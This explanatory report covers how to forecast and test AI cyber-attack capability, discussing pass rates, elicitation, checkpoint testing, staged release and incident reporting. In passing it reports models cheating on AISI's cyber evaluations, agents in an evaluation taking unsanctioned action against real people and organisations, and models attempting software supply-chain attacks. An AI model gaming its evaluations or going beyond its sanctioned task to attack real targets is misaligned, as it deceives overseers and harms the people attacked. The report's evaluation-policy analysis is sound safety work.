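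Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error made the range easier than AISI had intended by giving the models more access at the start, and that no security team was watching the network. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure capability and don't show which tasks the public versions would refuse.

Much of this skill seems to have been unintended. AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Found Zero-Days It Wasn't Trained to Find* reports that Mythos's ability to discover unknown software flaws was a by-product of general improvements in coding and reasoning. AISI sees the same trend more widely, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A developer who estimated cyber risk from the amount of cyber training would therefore have underestimated the risk. General software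 skill may be a usable predictor. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from METR's data, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for cyber tasks.

### Pass rates and smoother measures

The Zero Energy result is a pass rate, and pass rates can make gradual progress look sudden. If GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, a model with a true success rate of 22% would still fail them all about one time in twenty. A model with a true rate of 76% would succeed 11 times out of 11 about one time in twenty. A rise from 22% to 76% would be large, but smaller than a rise from 0% to 100%. AISI also thinks that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or other prompts. Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line of models, so Sol and Astra are not consecutive models in a single scaling series.

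Scores from a wider set of tasks show a less abrupt change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, compares the same two models on a set of attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. So the older model already scored well above zero on related tasks before the newer one beat AISI's range.

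The Last Ones also has a smoother measure, the average number of steps completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A forecaster who knew the Opus 4.6 average could have seen that a full attack was getting closer. Predicting the completion rate from that average is harder. If all steps were equally difficult and a run ended at its first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply about 95% success per step, and Opus 4.6 would finish about a fifth of its runs. It finished none of ten, which would happen about 9% of the time under those assumptions. That could be bad luck, or models may get stuck at a few hard steps. AISI saw this on its second range, where the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in one section.

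Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that developers can predict a model's loss without knowing what the model will be able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that tests before release don't reliably predict real-world risk. AISI says its own trend line can't predict when AI will reach a particular capability threshold.

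Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo take the opposite view, that most surprises come from harsh metrics and small tests. Forecasts from tests with hints give that view some support.

The cyber record supports the second group on one point. Earlier models could already complete shorter tasks and parts of longer attacks, so none of these skills was entirely new. But AISI was already using the smooth measure that this group recommends, and its estimate of the rate of improvement still went out of date within months, twice. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the data could no longer show the task length at which its reliability would begin to fall. For abilities that have a good test, planners should probably worry more about misjudging the rate of improvement than about an ability appearing with no earlier signs.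 Better metrics don't help with abilities that have no test, and the warning from Ganguli and colleagues fully applies to those.

### Testing earlier and harder

A developer can shrink the gap between tests by evaluating checkpoints during training instead of waiting for the finished model. Running the tests is fairly cheap. Constantin gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra to solve Zero Energy, so a dozen runs would cost around $2,000. Having a suitable test ready is much harder. One range that took five months to build was out of date on its first use.

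Pretraining checkpoints can also look weaker than the finished model. They typically fail long tasks that require tools, so evaluators have to test again at each later stage of training. Mythos Preview's second checkpoint shows how much one of those stages can add. Some problems appear only once people use the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before wider internal use of its agents. According to Anthropic, the most worrying behaviours appeared only later, in monitored use inside the company.

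Strong elicitation addresses a different error, underestimating a model that already exists. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its dangerous-capability tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A limited token budget can also lead to underestimates. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task when measuring time horizons. On the ranges, it allows up to 100 million and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

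Without the low limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate time horizons, and using the same limit for every model keeps the results comparable. Measuring a trend and finding the worst a model can do require different tests, and a company that only measures the trend will set its safeguards too late.

Elicitation can show that a model has an ability, but even thorough elicitation cannot show that it lacks one, because a better prompt or tool might bring the ability out later. High scores need checking too, because AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

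Some companies now act when they can't rule out a dangerous ability, without waiting for proof that it exists. Before Astra's release, early tests left OpenAI unable to rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the company's highest cyber level, so it scaled up testing of its safeguards. That level covers models that can, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out had become harder and more subjective, and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. This approach doesn't require a theory of when abilities appear, but it does require tests close enough to the dangerous ability to show that a model might have it.

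### Staged release and incident reports

If a developer can't be sure what a model will do, it can release the model to a few users first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company published a 244-page model card without making the model commercially available, which it had never done before. OpenAI gives a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 only to approved security users and monitors its use. Limited release gives defenders time to fix weaknesses and lets the developer learn from real use while it can still change the terms of access.

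Staged release does nothing about risks inside the company, where staff may use a model for weeks before any outsider does, or about theft of the model's weights. Other developers also limit the delay it can provide. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do so with the same lag, a restricted release delays wide access to those capabilities by about half a year, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

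Incident reporting is the only response that can reveal an ability or behaviour nobody thought to test for. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. In 2026, agents in a routine AISI cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and later published an analysis of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an attack through the software supply chain. On 28 September it also reported that, in a simulation that tests for this behaviour, GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

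Incident reports come after the event and cover only what someone noticed. An organisation that suffers a break-in may never learn that a model carried out most of it, and a developer may not recognise an odd result as a new ability. The law also excludes models below its compute threshold, so an incident involving a small but efficient model could go unreported.
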